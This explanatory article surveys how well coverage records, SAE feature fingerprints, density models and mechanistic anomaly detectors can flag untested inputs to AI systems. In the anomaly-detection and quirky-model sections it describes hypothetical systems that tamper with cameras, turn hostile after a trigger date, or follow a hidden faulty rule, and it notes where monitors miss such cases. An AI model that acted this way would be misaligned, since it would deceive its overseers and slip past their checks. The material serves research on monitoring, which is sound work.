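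Together, the ten benchmarks lacked 314 features, about 1% of the total. These included features labelled "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Individually, every benchmark except Vectara lacked at least 30% of the features. Coverage was also very uneven, and one of the best-covered features concerned English football, especially Manchester's teams.

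Many gaps don't matter for a particular benchmark. A mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to cover regulation. When Bohacek and colleagues asked an LLM which features were relevant to each benchmark, it selected between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama features. Some of these relevant features were missing from the benchmarks. AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, lacked one for "thorough and objective assessment of evidence". On another model, they found that SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, had little coverage of compilation and computer security. None of the twelve software projects in SWE-Bench is a compiler or a security tool, so this result is some evidence that the fingerprint detects real gaps.

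The low combined figure of 1% would be a problem for a monitor. A feature counts as covered after modest activation in a few tests, so the list of covered features fills up quickly, as it does with neuron coverage. The features left uncovered may rarely activate in use, and the monitor would then hardly ever raise an alarm.

Bohacek and colleagues also record how well the model did on each feature. If m_i is the model's score on item i, between 0 and 1, its score on feature c is

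Σ m_i s_c,i / Σ s_c,i.

If a feature has a strength of 3 in an item the model gets right and 1 in an item it gets wrong, the model's score on that feature is 3/4. A coverage record that included these scores could distinguish the tested features on which the model succeeded from those on which it failed. But a low score may only mean that the feature appears in hard questions, a problem that Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge.

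### Overlap between benchmarks

The Qwen Team compares fingerprints to find tests that repeat each other. On its measure, MATH, a set of competition problems, contains 63% of the features of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while GSM8K contains only 10% of MATH's. The Qwen Team concludes that developers who already use MATH can safely drop GSM8K when they rank models. This would be bad advice for a coverage record, because the other 37% of GSM8K's features would become untested.

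The Qwen Team also measures redundancy within a benchmark D. If c_n is the average share of the fingerprint F(D) that n randomly chosen items cover, the redundancy of a benchmark with N items is

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F(D)|.

In the toy example, any one prompt covers half of the fingerprint, two prompts cover 83% on average, and three cover all of it. The redundancy is (0.5 + 0.83 + 1) / 4, or 0.58. Without prompt B, the redundancy falls to 0.38.

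To check the measure, the Qwen Team drew random subsets from each of 17 benchmarks and tested how well the subsets preserved the ranking of 26 partly trained models. Benchmarks with redundant fingerprints could generally preserve the ranking with fewer questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Benchmark size may explain some of this correlation, since larger benchmarks tend to score higher on both measures. Size can't explain all of it, because GSM8K, with 1,319 items, was more redundant than a general-knowledge benchmark with 3,000.

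Overlap between fingerprints also predicted which benchmarks rank models alike. Over 28 pairs of benchmarks, the correlation was 0.68, and it rose to 0.76 after correcting for the models' general ability. The Qwen Team calls a benchmark out-of-distribution (OOD) if it overlaps little with the existing suite. This method compares a whole benchmark with a collection of benchmarks, so the result provides little evidence about whether it can recognise a single unusual prompt.

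*Qwen-Scope* includes one test on individual texts. A program labels a text as toxic if the text activates any of a few features that occurred mostly in toxic examples. The program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.90 on new English texts. Features can therefore support decisions about single inputs, at least for a known category with thousands of labelled examples, but an untested kind of input has no such examples.

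### Filling the gaps in training data

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that missing features can matter. They start with a small training set and a larger collection of texts for the same task. An LLM selects the features relevant to the task. Feature activation coverage is the number of these features that the training set activates, divided by the number that the larger collection activates. For each missing feature, another LLM writes new examples, and the researchers keep only those that activate the feature strongly enough.

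They tested this on toxicity detection. Across the training sets they compared, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the resulting detector's average precision, which is 100% when a detector ranks every toxic text above every harmless one. Average precision was 39.0% with the original training data, 58.8% with the best competing method of generating examples, and 62.6% with theirs.

The correlation alone could reflect other differences between the datasets, such as their size. Li and colleagues therefore kept the number of new examples at 200 and varied the share of missing features that these examples covered, from 30% to 100%. The detector improved at each step. On a different task, instruction following, 2,000 examples produced with their method worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method.

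These results concern training data, not test data. The study also doesn't measure whether a live input is more likely to cause an error when it has a feature missing from the dataset. Cody and colleagues did measure this for missing combinations of conditions.

The number of gaps also depends on the strength above which Li and colleagues count a feature as active. A higher threshold left fewer missing features because it also removed features from the larger collection. The detector improved when they raised the threshold from 1 to 2, but got worse at 4 because too few target features remained.

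### Whether the features are reliable

A fingerprint's quality depends on the list of features used to build it, and that list is not unique. Rumbelow cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features even when only their random starting values differ. Two developers with the same model and the same tests could therefore record different gaps in test coverage.

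Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis of Llama with the activations and SAE of a different model, Gemma. The two analyses agreed on broad themes but not on individual features. For example, Llama's SAE had a feature for explaining how long something takes, while the closest feature in Gemma's SAE covered dates and number sequences in general. Agreement on themes is enough for finding ideas for new tests, but an automatic monitor checks exact features, so it could raise an alarm with one SAE and not with the other.

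They also ran the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the test items. The coverage scores hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.025. This rules out the choice of test items as a source of error, but every run used the same SAE, so the scores could still depend on which SAE is used.

Li and colleagues argue that different model families share a feature space, because examples written to fill gaps in Llama's features also improved Mistral and Qwen models. But those models received ordinary text, and useful training text can help several models even if their features differ. In one comparison, examples based on Llama's features improved a Qwen model more than examples based on Qwen's own, by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of Llama's features. If they are right, a model's own SAE isn't necessarily the best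 record of its gaps.

Feature labels can also be unreliable. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well different methods detect 500 named concepts in text. Rumbelow reports that the SAE feature already labelled with a concept detected it with an average AUROC of 0.755, while a method that counts words reached 0.931. When researchers used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAE reached 0.911, so much of the problem came from how features were matched to labels. A tester who sees that "refusals" are missing from a fingerprint therefore can't assume that no test involved a refusal.

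Regions and features also describe the same layer differently. Rumbelow compared EP exemplars with about 16,000 SAE features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by checking which tokens activated each one most strongly. In the dictionary with 203 regions, about one exemplar in five closely matched a feature. Even with 20,295 regions, only 4% of the features closely matched an exemplar, or 7% when using each region's average direction instead of its exemplar. Rumbelow notes that a poor match on this test doesn't prove that either method misses a concept.

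Some gaps in test coverage can't appear in any fingerprint. Bohacek and colleagues point out that their method detects only concepts that the SAE represents. An SAE trained on one layer can also miss skills that depend on several, which Li and colleagues give as a likely reason for their method's limits in mathematics and programming. A live prompt about something for which the SAE has no feature will still activate features for its language, format and related subjects. If the tests covered all of those, the monitor will accept the prompt.

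## The objection that untested does not mean wrong

A coverage alarm means that testers never tried anything like the current input. The system may still get that input right, and it may get other inputs wrong without raising an alarm, so Guérin and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch.

Even a flawless coverage monitor could miss most errors. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them of an untested kind, and gets 10% of the untested ones wrong but only 1% of the others. The monitor would flag all 100 untested inputs but catch only 10 of the 109 errors.

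| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tested kinds of input | 9,801 | 99 |
| Untested kinds of input | 90 | 10 |

In this example, a monitor that flags exactly the untested inputs raises 100 alarms, 90 of them for correct answers. It catches 10 of the 109 errors, or 9%. Untested inputs are ten times as likely as the others to produce an error, but they are too rare to account for most of the errors.

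### Stopping a robot when its input does not compress

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, contains a simple proposal for a gate and a version of this objection. The opening question is whether a trained system in an unfamiliar situation could keep its skills but abandon its intended goal. One commenter argues that it could, because the many abstractions a model relies on may not all fail together outside the training data, and those that support its good behaviour may fail before those that support its skills.

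Another participant proposes shutting the system down whenever an input falls outside the training distribution. An autoencoder tries to compress each input, and the part that it can't compress shows how unfamiliar the input is. If E compresses an input x and D reconstructs it, one way to write the rule is to stop when

‖x − D(E(x))‖ > τ.

In the participant's example, a factory robot drops a component, tries to retrieve it and opens an emergency exit. The daylight, sky and buildings outside don't fit the autoencoder's representation of factory scenes, so the left-over part is large. A simpler controller then takes over and stops the robot.

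An input may compress well and still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the factory installs a new machine with its own AI. The robot never trained alongside another AI, so it may pursue the wrong goal near the new machine. But the machine may look enough like ordinary factory equipment to compress well, and then the gate does nothing.

Shortening the code would not be enough to solve this, according to the reply, because the autoencoder may give an input a different code from the one a person would choose. Developers could collect training examples for all 1,024 values of a ten-bit code, but if the new machine gets the code for a conveyor belt, the record will show that code as thoroughly tested, and the robot may treat the machine as a conveyor belt. The reply cites adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, as evidence that networks group inputs in unexpected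 ways. The same problem affects any record that stores cells, activation patterns or exemplars, because even complete coverage of a representation gives little information about inputs that the representation confuses.

### Adding up prediction errors

The participant who proposed the shutdown rule then suggests a second check. Each time the system acts, it also predicts its next few sensor readings, including the effects of its own action. When the outcome is uncertain, it predicts probabilities, such as the chances that a coin lands on heads, tails or its edge. A separate process compares the predictions with the actual readings and adds up the errors. If the total exceeds some multiple of the normal total in simulation, the process stops the machine.

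Suppose a process adds up the errors from the last 50 frames, normally 1 per frame, and stops the robot when the total exceeds 150. If the new machine's movement raises the error to 9 per frame, the total passes 150 after 13 frames. At ten frames per second, the robot has then been acting on a mistaken view of the machine for 1.3 seconds. If the machine raises the error to only 2 per frame, the total never exceeds 100 and the robot continues.

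This check can catch some inputs that compress well but that the system misunderstands. It can't catch a system that correctly predicts the consequences of its actions and acts badly anyway. If the robot predicts that it will knock the machine over and then does so, no prediction error accumulates. The thread began with this worry, because a system that abandons its goal might still be able to predict the world.

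The participant offers the idea tentatively and has not worked out how to sum the errors. The participant also proposes adding inputs with high errors to the training data, but only with human approval. Without that approval, the robot could freeze at the exit, train on the outdoor scene, continue until the next input with a high error, and gradually leave the factory.

### Detectors that measure something else

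*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general case against novelty detectors. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who filled gaps in training data.) Most of the methods it examines use a classifier trained only on ordinary data. Some measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measure shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

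Nothing in training makes a classifier learn differences that don't help it separate its own classes. To show this, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The activations for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A coverage record built from the same layer would probably miss most of the dogs too, whether it stored boxes, averages or exemplars.

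They estimated how often such overlap occurs by training a simple classifier on the activations of both ordinary and unfamiliar images. This gave the classifier an advantage over a real monitor, which has no unfamiliar examples to learn from. It still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from a set of similar images of other classes, even with activations from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. They call the remaining error, over 5%, irreducible. That claim is too strong, because the classifier could only draw straight boundaries, and a more flexible one might do better.

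Even when the activations contain the necessary information, a detector may not find it. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in activation space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, so developers can't choose them for inputs they didn't foresee. The directions that worked best for one set of images also made detection worse on others.

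A classifier's uncertainty about the label is a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is unsure which label to give, and its uncertainty barely separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones (an AUROC of about 0.6). Classifiers are also often confident about unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

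In a similar test on text, a language model called BART judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, more than 95% of the items from a different dataset, SNLI, passed as ordinary. Li and colleagues count these as failures. But SNLI poses the same kind of problem, so BART may have answered many of them correctly. If the monitor is meant to catch errors, only the wrong answers should count as misses.

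### Why a better model of the data is not enough

Developers could instead model the ordinary data directly and flag inputs that the model considers improbable. Let p(x) be the probability density of an input x in the ordinary data, and q(x) its density among inputs from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from elsewhere are proportional to

q(x) / p(x).

Knowing p(x), the density of ordinary data, is not enough to judge how suspicious an input is. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the ordinary density is then e^(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at x = 2 and about 1/400 at x = −2. A perfect model of the ordinary data gives both values the same density, so it can't show that x = 2 is far more suspicious.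 Its AUROC is 0.86. A bad model centred far below zero would score higher values as more unusual and reach 0.92, the best possible AUROC in this example.

Nobody can write down q(x) for unforeseen inputs. Li and colleagues call for methods that try to estimate how likely an input is to have come from a different distribution, but this requires some assumption about what other distributions look like. Their own experiment shows the problem. They trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an extra "other" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

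They also question whether developers should want an alarm at all. Images from a different hospital differ from the training data, but doctors usually want a system to interpret them rather than reject them. Training a system to raise alarms can also make it less capable. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a collection of outside images, it detected unfamiliar classes better on most test sets, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

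### Checking why the system gave its answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors how a system reaches an output rather than how unusual the input is. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a system that guards a diamond in a vault. Researchers first find the normal reason for a pattern in training, such as why the predicted camera images show the diamond still in place. For each new input, they test whether that reason still applies. If the predicted images look normal only because the system plans to tamper with the camera, the normal reason no longer applies, and the monitor raises an alarm.

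In principle, this answers both parts of the objection. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Mark Xu, a researcher at the center, gives the example of a system that has learned to add numbers. If the system applies the same algorithm to larger numbers than it has ever been given, the monitor should accept them, even though nobody tested them. The monitor should flag an ordinary-looking result if the system produced it in a new way.

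Xu sketches how this could work with two sensors, a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present half the time in training, so each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time because the same diamond triggers both. Any good explanation of the training data has to include this common cause. If an action tampers with each sensor separately, both still report a diamond, but the common cause no longer explains why they agree.

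In another of his examples, a system behaves well until day 50 and then attacks people. If training covers only 40 days, no bad behaviour occurs during training. But an explanation of the good behaviour has to mention that the system checks the date and that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the monitor can raise an alarm before anyone knows what the system will do next.

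The same rule would flag a harmless system that sees the year 2024 for the first time. Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if live inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. He expects roughly one input in a million to contain something new after a million samples, though the rate would be higher with many different rare mechanisms. This argument fails when the world changes, which is when people would most want a monitor.

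Filan objects that good responses to new situations can also require new reasoning. If a meteor threatened the earth, people would want an AI system to find a new way to deflect it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. A definition of "mechanism" broad enough to cover every sensible response to a surprise might also cover a system that had been waiting for a chance to rebel.

Xu calls this an "extremely valid objection" and proposes checking only part of the process. The system may protect the diamond in any way, including a new one, but the diamond must appear on camera for the normal reason, that it is there. Researchers would have to separate this part of the process from the system's planning, and Xu admits he has no precise definition of a mechanism.

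One participant in the LessWrong thread argues that any machinery that works after deployment must also have been active in training, or training could not have shaped it. This gives researchers a chance to find dangerous machinery before deployment. It also means that a system could use familiar machinery for a bad purpose, and a monitor that flags new internal activity might then flag nothing.

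### Tests on models with two ways of answering

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides a way to test the idea. Researchers train a language model to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. They then fit a detector using only Alice's easy questions, with no examples of the faulty rule, and check whether it can separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

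Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran a larger test with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on tasks including arithmetic, city populations and text sentiment. They suspected that earlier detectors had only been responding to the name Bob, so they used 16 names for each role and kept the test names out of the detectors' reference data. On every task but one, the extra names made detection harder or no easier.

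This set-up separates novelty from faulty reasoning. All the test questions are harder than the reference questions and contain new names, but only those with a Bob-like name trigger the faulty rule. A detector that reacted only to novelty would flag the other questions too.

The best method had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama. It used unlabelled test examples, looking for directions in which those examples varied unusually, which isn't possible when a monitor has to catch the first case. Detectors that used only the reference examples did modestly worse. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. In some of these tasks Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But detection was also poor on the populations and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned the rule.

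Johnston and colleagues tried a score that is very close to a feature fingerprint used as a live monitor. It counts the sparse autoencoder features that a test prompt activates but that no reference example activated. They conclude that no detector they tried, including this one, works across all models and tasks.

The detectors detect a different way of answering almost regardless of whether the answer is wrong. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and Llama's best detector had an AUROC of 0.806 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.766 where they disagree. On Mistral, the figures were 0.926 and 0.964. An alarm about a correct answer may still be useful, because a faulty rule that works on one question can fail on the next, but it counts as a false alarm by the standard of Guérin and colleagues.

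### Whether coverage follows errors

Software-testing researchers have long disputed whether neuron coverage is closely related to a network's quality. Studies criticizing neuron coverage appeared from 2019 to 2022, mostly about image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on transformer language models with up to seven billion parameters.

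Researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions, one with harmless changes that left the model's answer the same and one with harmful changes that made it wrong. In one question, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect on the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" produced an error. Both versions are new to the model, so comparing them separates the effect of an error from the effect of a new input.

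The table shows how much the altered texts added to the coverage of the originals in decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT-2 and LLaMA.

| What the criterion counts | Harmless changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a high threshold | +1.9 points | +4.1 points |
| Intervals of each neuron's range, 100 per neuron | +3.8 points | +4.2 points |
| Neurons outside their range in training | +21.6 points | +22.1 points |
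| Causal links between neurons | +0.1 points | +0.6 points |

All four differences are statistically significant, but most are small. Across all criteria and model types, errors added on average only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than harmless changes according to the abstract, or 0.28 according to the detailed results. The third row is the most relevant to monitors that check ranges or boxes. Misspellings pushed many neurons outside their usual range, whether or not the misspellings caused an error.

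This result supports only a narrow conclusion. The harmful changes are small edits that attack programs selected because they fool the model, rather than new topics or new kinds of request. Ren and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the words in a text, which can hide the effect of one altered word. Most importantly, they compared errors with correct answers among new inputs, but did not measure whether new inputs cause more errors than familiar ones. In the experiment with rotated digits, images with missing combinations of conditions did cause more errors.

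Coverage was a much better guide to how varied a test set is. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. Coverage ranked the sets correctly by variety in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion, and in 18 of 22 combinations for translation and summarisation. In 30 of 33 combinations, coverage also rose when they added more texts of the same class and rose again when they used texts of two classes instead. Several failures occurred because a low threshold had already brought coverage close to 100%.

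Coverage can also help testers find errors. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and altered them at random until they had 10,000 new ones, of which 1,589 made the model change its answer. When they kept texts that increased coverage and altered those further, the number rose to 2,045. This is a gain of 4.56 percentage points, as the paper's abstract states, although its introduction gives 3.35%. The gain required three coverage criteria used together, and each criterion alone found only between 15 and 226 additional errors. Even a weak signal can be useful in such a search, because the program applies it thousands of times and checks every result. But a live monitor has to judge each input once and usually has no correct answer to check against.

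### What defenders of coverage monitors can still claim

Defenders can accept that most untested inputs are harmless and still argue for an alarm. Their claim is about evidence: the test results don't show how the system handles this kind of input. Whether the operator should then stop the system depends on the costs. If p is the chance of an error, L the harm it would do and c the cost of a stop, stopping is worthwhile when

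p × L > c.

In the example of 10,000 inputs, suppose a stop does 1 unit of harm and an error does 50, so stopping is worthwhile when p is above 2%. The chance of an error is 10% for untested inputs and 1% for the others. Stopping on all 100 untested inputs does 100 units of harm and prevents 10 errors, which would have done 500. The monitor is worth having even though 90% of its alarms are for correct answers and it misses 91% of the errors.

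This defence needs evidence that untested inputs are riskier, and developers rarely know the error rate p for a kind of input they never tested. They can estimate p by deliberately leaving some kinds of input out of the record and measuring the system's error rate on them. The estimate is accurate only if the kinds nobody thought of are about as difficult as those left out.

A monitor designed to predict errors has this problem too. If it learns from past errors, it has no examples from a kind of input that nobody has tested, so its predictions for that kind are also untested. Because a coverage record needs no examples of failure, it is a reasonable addition to an error predictor. But adding the two scores may not help. When Li and colleagues combined a distance score with an uncertainty score, the result improved for some networks on one dataset but showed no clear advantage on others.

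Defenders can't claim that an input is safe just because it raises no alarm. At best, its chance of error is the error rate from testing, which is 1% in the example. Even this holds only if the representation can distinguish untested inputs from tested ones, which the three-class network failed to do with cats and dogs.

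## Whether a finite test set can cover a high-dimensional input space

A coverage record is useful only if the tests cover most of the regions where ordinary live inputs fall. Otherwise nearly every input counts as untested, and an alarm carries no information. The number of tests needed depends heavily on the number of dimensions, which are the separate values that describe an input.

### Counting cells

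Suppose an input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the record divides each range into ten equal intervals. This creates 10^d cells. In six dimensions, a million tests can fill every cell if no two tests share one. In twenty dimensions, they fill at most 10⁶/10²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁴ of the cells. Text has even more possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens.

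Random tests do worse than these limits because some of them land in the same cell. A million random tests in six dimensions leave about 37% of the cells empty, and filling them all would take about 14 million tests.

Using larger cells reduces the number of tests needed, but also the number of untested inputs detected. The table assumes twenty dimensions, a million tests drawn uniformly at random, and live inputs from the same distribution as the tests, so every alarm is false.

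| How the record divides the dimensions | Cells | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten intervals each | 10²⁰ | almost 100% |
| Three intervals each | 3.5 billion | 99.97% |
| Two intervals each | 1.05 million | 39% |
| Two intervals for ten dimensions, the rest ignored | 1,024 | 0% |

With the finest record, the monitor flags almost every input. In the coarsest record, every cell is full, so the monitor never raises an alarm, however strange the input. An intermediate record doesn't solve the problem. If it splits each of eighteen dimensions in half, the monitor would flag 2.2% of ordinary inputs, but only because the tests happened to miss those cells. A new kind of input would land in one of these empty cells only by chance.

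### Whether real inputs fill all those dimensions

This count assumes that inputs spread evenly through the space, but real inputs don't. Most sequences of 20 tokens are gibberish that no user would type, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. If the manifold hypothesis holds, real data lie near a low-dimensional surface, and the tests have to cover only that surface. A curve 100 units long, for example, needs only 500 exemplars that each cover a radius of 0.1, however many dimensions the surrounding space has.

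Rumbelow's exemplar dictionaries are weak evidence that a finite test set can cover a high-dimensional input space. They stopped growing even though each activation has 2,304 dimensions, but the distance threshold is set to include a fixed percentage of activation pairs, which almost guarantees that result. At 1%, the average exemplar covers about 1% of all activations, so a thousand independent exemplars would leave only about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004%, uncovered. Even a dictionary built from random noise in 2,304 dimensions would therefore stop growing at roughly that size. The threshold for that noise would be an angle of about 87 degrees, so an activation almost perpendicular to an exemplar would count as covered. The real dictionary at 1% had 5,796 regions, more than the noise would need.

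The thresholds are more informative than the number of regions. Two random directions are usually close to perpendicular, and they tend to be closer in higher dimensions. The real threshold at 1% was 77 degrees, which matches noise with about 110 dimensions. The threshold at 8% matches about 200. Activations aren't noise, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the effective number of dimensions is far below 2,304 and far above the six that a million tests could fill at a fine resolution.

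The coverage of a full dictionary also depends on the text used to build it. Chat fills more regions than code does, so a dictionary that has stopped growing on code may still have many gaps for chat.

### Inputs outside the range of the tests

Perhaps a test set can cover a live input that isn't near any one test, as long as the input lies between several of them. Predicting between known points is called interpolation, and predicting beyond them is called extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) places the boundary between the two at the edge of the known points' convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

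They build on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points approaches

1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d.

This threshold is about 50 points for d = 20 and 11 trillion for d = 100, although the theorem is exact only in the limit. The geometric reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume in high dimensions lies near the boundary. In a unit cube, the share of the volume within 0.05 of the surface is 19% in two dimensions, 88% in twenty and 99.997% in a hundred.

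Even if the manifold hypothesis holds and the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the number of points needed for a convex hull to contain new samples can grow exponentially. Balestriero and colleagues found this when they sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on the dimension of the curve. A few exemplars could cover the same curve, so this result is a problem for records that store a hull, but not for those that compare new inputs with nearby stored points.

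They found the same pattern in real images. They passed each image through a network trained on ImageNet, picked some of its 512 activations at random, and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Dataset | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A monitor that used the hull of all 512 activations would flag almost every ordinary image. Image classifiers still do well on these images, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is not a sign that a model will fail.

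How far an input lies outside the hull may matter more than whether it lies outside at all. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that classifying images requires extrapolation even with 64 learned features, but calls its extent "significant yet limited". *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for certain functions of infinitely many variables, with errors that still shrink steadily outside the sampled region, though perhaps more slowly. However, the proof's method requires knowing in advance how much each variable matters, which neural network developers rarely know.

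### New combinations of tested features

An input can be new as a whole even if the tests covered every part of it. In the toy example, the request for a Python program that calculates percentages is such an input. A list of single features would not show that these inputs are untested.

Recording pairs of features would catch some of these cases, as t-way coverage does for named conditions, but the number of pairs is large. An SAE with 16,384 features has

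16,384 × 16,383 / 2 ≈ 134 million pairs.

Recording which pairs of features have been tested takes only 17 MB at one bit per pair, but testing every pair is much harder. A prompt that activates 50 features contains 1,225 pairs, so ten thousand such prompts could cover at most about 12 million pairs, or 9% of the total. Many of the remaining pairs will never occur in use, but nobody knows in advance which ones. There are also about 733 billion combinations of three features.

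Choosing whether to record single features or pairs of features leads to the same problem as choosing a cell size. A list of single features soon fills up, so the monitor rarely flags anything. If the monitor records pairs instead, and each pair in an ordinary prompt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being new, it will flag 71% of ordinary prompts.

Counting active features might make a list of pairs unnecessary. *At the Edge of Understanding* finds that unusual prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and prompts with small typos, activate more SAE features in language models than normal prompts do. But a typo can raise the count even when the request is ordinary, and a new combination of familiar features might not raise it at all.

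### Density models that rate unfamiliar data as more likely

A monitor can flag inputs with a low probability density without counting cells, because a density model assigns a value to every possible input, including those between the known ones.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such a monitor can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on one set of images and tested it on another. The table shows the results in bits per dimension, where lower means a higher density.

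| Training images | New images from the same dataset | Images from a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST, clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles thus assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to the kind of picture it was trained on. The difference of about 1.08 bits applies to each of an image's 3,072 values, so the density of a typical house number was higher by a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰. A detector that flags low-density inputs would have missed nearly all of the house numbers. Two other common types of density model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues advise against using these models to detect unfamiliar inputs until researchers understand the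 behaviour better.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why generative models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high density. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, so a very thin region can have an enormous density and almost no probability.

In their example, a model in three dimensions puts nearly all its probability in a pancake with width σ and thickness ε, and a tiny share δ in a thin needle with length σ and thickness ε. The needle has a higher density than the pancake whenever ε < σδ. If σ is 1, δ is one in a million and ε is one in ten million, the needle's density is ten times the pancake's, but the model generates a point in the needle only about once in a million samples.

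Simple images such as house numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals, so they can lie in such a thin region. This would also explain why the failure occurs in only one direction. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its density is high and the region around it extends in many directions. They report that this matches or beats the best earlier detectors that use the same models. The explanation assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. *Resultant* (2024), a later paper, lists several rival explanations, such as the models' focus on local pixel patterns, and still calls the failure unresolved.

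Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model wouldn't be enough, because density depends on how developers represent the data. Suppose a sensor value x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range. If the developers record x² instead, they lose no information, but the density becomes 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. A monitor that flags densities below 0.6 would now flag x = 0.9, although the sensor hasn't changed. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detectors rely on strong hidden assumptions, which developers should state.

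### When a detector can learn what is out-of-distribution

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether any method of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs could succeed. Their detector learns only from ordinary examples, then receives a mixture of ordinary and OOD inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the performance of the best detector in its class as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation under consideration.

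Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended this work and disproved a conjecture from its earlier version. The main results depend on certain assumptions.

| Ordinary and OOD inputs | Other assumptions | Learnable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May overlap | At least two detectors that disagree about some input | No | Fang and colleagues |
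| Don't overlap | Detectors with finite VC dimension that can flag any input and can accept infinitely many | No | Fang and colleagues |
| Don't overlap | Detectors are fully connected networks | Only if the number of possible inputs is finite | Fang and colleagues |
| Don't overlap | Any detector | No | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| Lie more than a known distance τ apart | Ordinary inputs lie in a region of limited size | Yes | Garov and Chaudhuri |
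| Lie more than a known distance τ apart | Region of any size | Yes, but with no fixed number of examples | Garov and Chaudhuri |

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of detectors is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. When the VC dimension is finite, ordinary classification is normally learnable, but out-of-distribution (OOD) detection may not be.

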